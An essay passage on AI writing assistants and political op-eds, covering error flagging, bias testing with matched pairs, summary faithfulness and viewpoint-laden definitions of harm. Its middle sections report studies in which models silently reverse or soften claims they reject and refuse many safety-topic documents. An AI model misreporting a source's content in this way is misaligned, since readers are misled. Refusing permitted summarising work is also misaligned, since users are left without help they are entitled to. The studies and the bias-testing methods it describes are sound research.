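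That is the best of the three options if the assistant uses it sparingly. On X, people and now AI systems write short corrections, called Community Notes, for misleading posts, and volunteers rate them. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, raters most often criticised the AI-written notes as unnecessary, but praised their sourcing and neutral tone. An assistant should likewise name its source and ignore errors that don't affect the argument.

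If the writer reads the flag and keeps "doubled" anyway, the assistant should still finish the proofread, since the decision belongs to the person who signs. It should not invent support for the figure or make it sound more credible. If the writer answers, "I know, but nobody will check", a request for a more convincing version is a request to help deceive people.

### When errors cluster on one side

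A fair assistant can still flag one side's writing more often than the other's. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that among posts Community Notes marked as misleading, 2.3 times as many were by Republicans as by Democrats. A note needs agreement from raters with diverse views, so partisan fact-checkers can't explain the gap. But the count covers only posts that someone wrote a note about, so it doesn't measure how often each side is wrong in general.

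Suppose 1,000 people on each side of an issue submit an op-ed, and 46 op-eds from one side and 20 from the other include a false figure. An assistant that catches every error will flag 46 op-eds from the first side and 20 from the second. This passes the reversal check, because the assistant would flag the same false figure in an op-ed from either side. To make the totals match, it would have to ignore 26 real errors on the first side or invent 26 on the second.

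Counting flags therefore can't show whether an assistant is biased. A better test is to plant equally serious errors in both sides' texts. If the assistant catches 90 of 100 errors on one side and 60 of 100 on the other, it is biased, even if it flags both sides equally often in ordinary use. The tester should also include true figures that sound unlikely, since a biased assistant may flag those on one side only.

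Flagging factual errors can also miss claims that are accurate but misleading. Among the gun letters, the one that mentions the cousin's town misleads even if the town really had no shootings last year. An assistant that checks only whether numbers are correct will favour whichever side is better at misleading people with accurate numbers.

A provider can't rely on cross-party agreement to settle the hard cases. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* reports that Community Notes contributors often struggle to reach a consensus on politically charged claims. An assistant has to rely on something short of consensus, such as a named public source that the writer can check.

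### Whether models bend what they do not believe

Models' own beliefs can also affect how they report a text. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Zahraei, Singh and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of documents, each presenting a claim as the finding of a large study. The documents in a pair differed only in the claim, which models accept in one and reject in the other. Models then summarised each document in one sentence. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if it added a separate disclaimer.

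Every model was less faithful to claims it rejected, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and reported rejected claims faithfully only two-thirds of the time. On safety-related subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, Claude refused 46.6% of the documents, while one version of Tulu 3, an open model, reversed the claim in 46.9% of its summaries without indicating the change, which would have misled readers about what the document said.

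On political and moral questions, where the models had no firm belief about the facts, the gap was close to zero, which is reassuring about most polemics. But when Claude had to reason before summarising, its faithfulness on these and other unsettled subjects fell to 30.7%, largely because it treated the documents as satire or fiction. It may have done so partly because the documents were artificial.

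Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker effect in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. Nine models turned short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Altering the facts lowered faithfulness by only 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The measured drop was 0.18 when a less reliable AI judge scored the sentences.

The two results are compatible. These local facts were obscure, and even the best model correctly sorted the lists into true, altered and invented only 54% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. A model can't correct a false claim if it lacks the information to identify it as false. When a model did have the right information, it sometimes overrode the input. For example, Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain and wrote 1620, the correct year. The risk for a writer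 is therefore greatest where the model is most confident, since some of what it treats as certain will be wrong or out of date.

### Whether a summary should comment on a false claim

"The writer says gun deaths doubled" is an accurate summary of the op-ed, but it can mislead, depending on what the reader wants from it. It is enough for someone preparing a reply, who needs to know what the writer claimed, but someone who wants to know what is happening to gun deaths will come away with a false belief unless the assistant adds context.

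The assistant can serve both readers by keeping the writer's claim separate from the official count: "The writer says gun deaths doubled. (The official count rose from 50 to 60.)" The reader can then tell which statement comes from the op-ed and which from the assistant. If the summary said "The writer says gun deaths rose by 20%," the figure would match the official count, but the summary would misreport what the writer said.

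A summary that softens a claim is harder to spot than one that reverses it. Zahraei and colleagues also gave seven models 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. The models summarised between 37% and 46% of the posts unfaithfully, mostly by weakening the claims. A health official who relied on these summaries would underestimate how boldly people were making the claims.

Telling the model to report only what the document says and add no judgment of its own helped most of the fifteen models but made five less faithful. Without this instruction, one Gemma model restated false claims accurately and attached a separate note. The instruction ruled out the note, and the model's faithfulness on one group of subjects fell by 26.3 points. A better instruction would be to report the claim as written and put any doubts outside the summary.

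### Whether "harm" hides a viewpoint

All these limits rely on words whose meaning is part of the dispute. Many opponents of abortion believe that it kills a child, so to them a leaflet telling women where to get an abortion promotes violence as surely as the leaflet about the gun dealer does. Some people regard the sentence "a trans woman is a man" as an attack on trans people's dignity, and others as a plain statement about biology. A provider that classes one side's opinion as "harm" or "hatred" can refuse to help with that side's letters while sincerely believing that it is applying a neutral rule.

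The reversal check doesn't settle such cases, because the two sides disagree about which features of the original the reversed text should keep. An opponent of abortion would compare the clinic's leaflet with one that promotes killing adults, while a supporter of abortion rights would compare it with one that encourages women to continue their pregnancies.

Lists of protected groups raise a similar problem. OpenAI names race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability among the traits its rule on hatred covers. The rule applies to a nationalist who calls an ethnic group parasites, but not to a socialist who says the same of landlords. One reason for the difference is that landlords can sell their property, while people can't change their ethnicity. But people can change their religion, which is on the list, and governments have also murdered people as class enemies.

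Narrow definitions remove much of the difficulty. An assistant can check whether a text tells readers to attack people, or says that some group is less than human, without deciding who is right about gender or property. On that basis, it would correct both the sentence about trans women and a reply calling the sentence's writer a bigot. It would also correct both the clinic's leaflet and one that calls abortion murder. Some people consider the clinic's leaflet a call to violence and others don't, so the provider takes a position however it classifies the leaflet, and it should admit this.

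Even a narrow rule against calls for violence can help one side more than the other. A dictator can send troops without writing a leaflet, while the opposition may have to urge its readers to fight. A provider might accept this imbalance because it can't tell from a pasted text which uprisings are just.

Publishing the rules lets people argue with them. OpenAI cites the need for "a clear public framework" as a reason for its Model Spec, and anyone who objects to the list of protected groups can at least find it. But a published definition doesn't show how a model applies it. When Lam and colleagues tested software that matches texts to written concepts, it was right 85.8% of the time, and errors like these matter much more if they mostly affect one side.

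Matched pairs can reveal bias in how an assistant applies these limits, provided they include texts close to the limit. Any competent model will treat two calls for murder alike. A tester is more likely to find bias by submitting "they are ruining this town" about ten different groups and checking whether the assistant calls it hateful for only some of them.

Even with these limits, people on opposite sides of an issue will disagree about whether some texts are harm or opinion. The assistant should treat these texts as opinion. If it helps with one it should have refused, people can still answer the text, whereas a mistaken refusal disadvantages one side of a live dispute in every conversation where it comes up.
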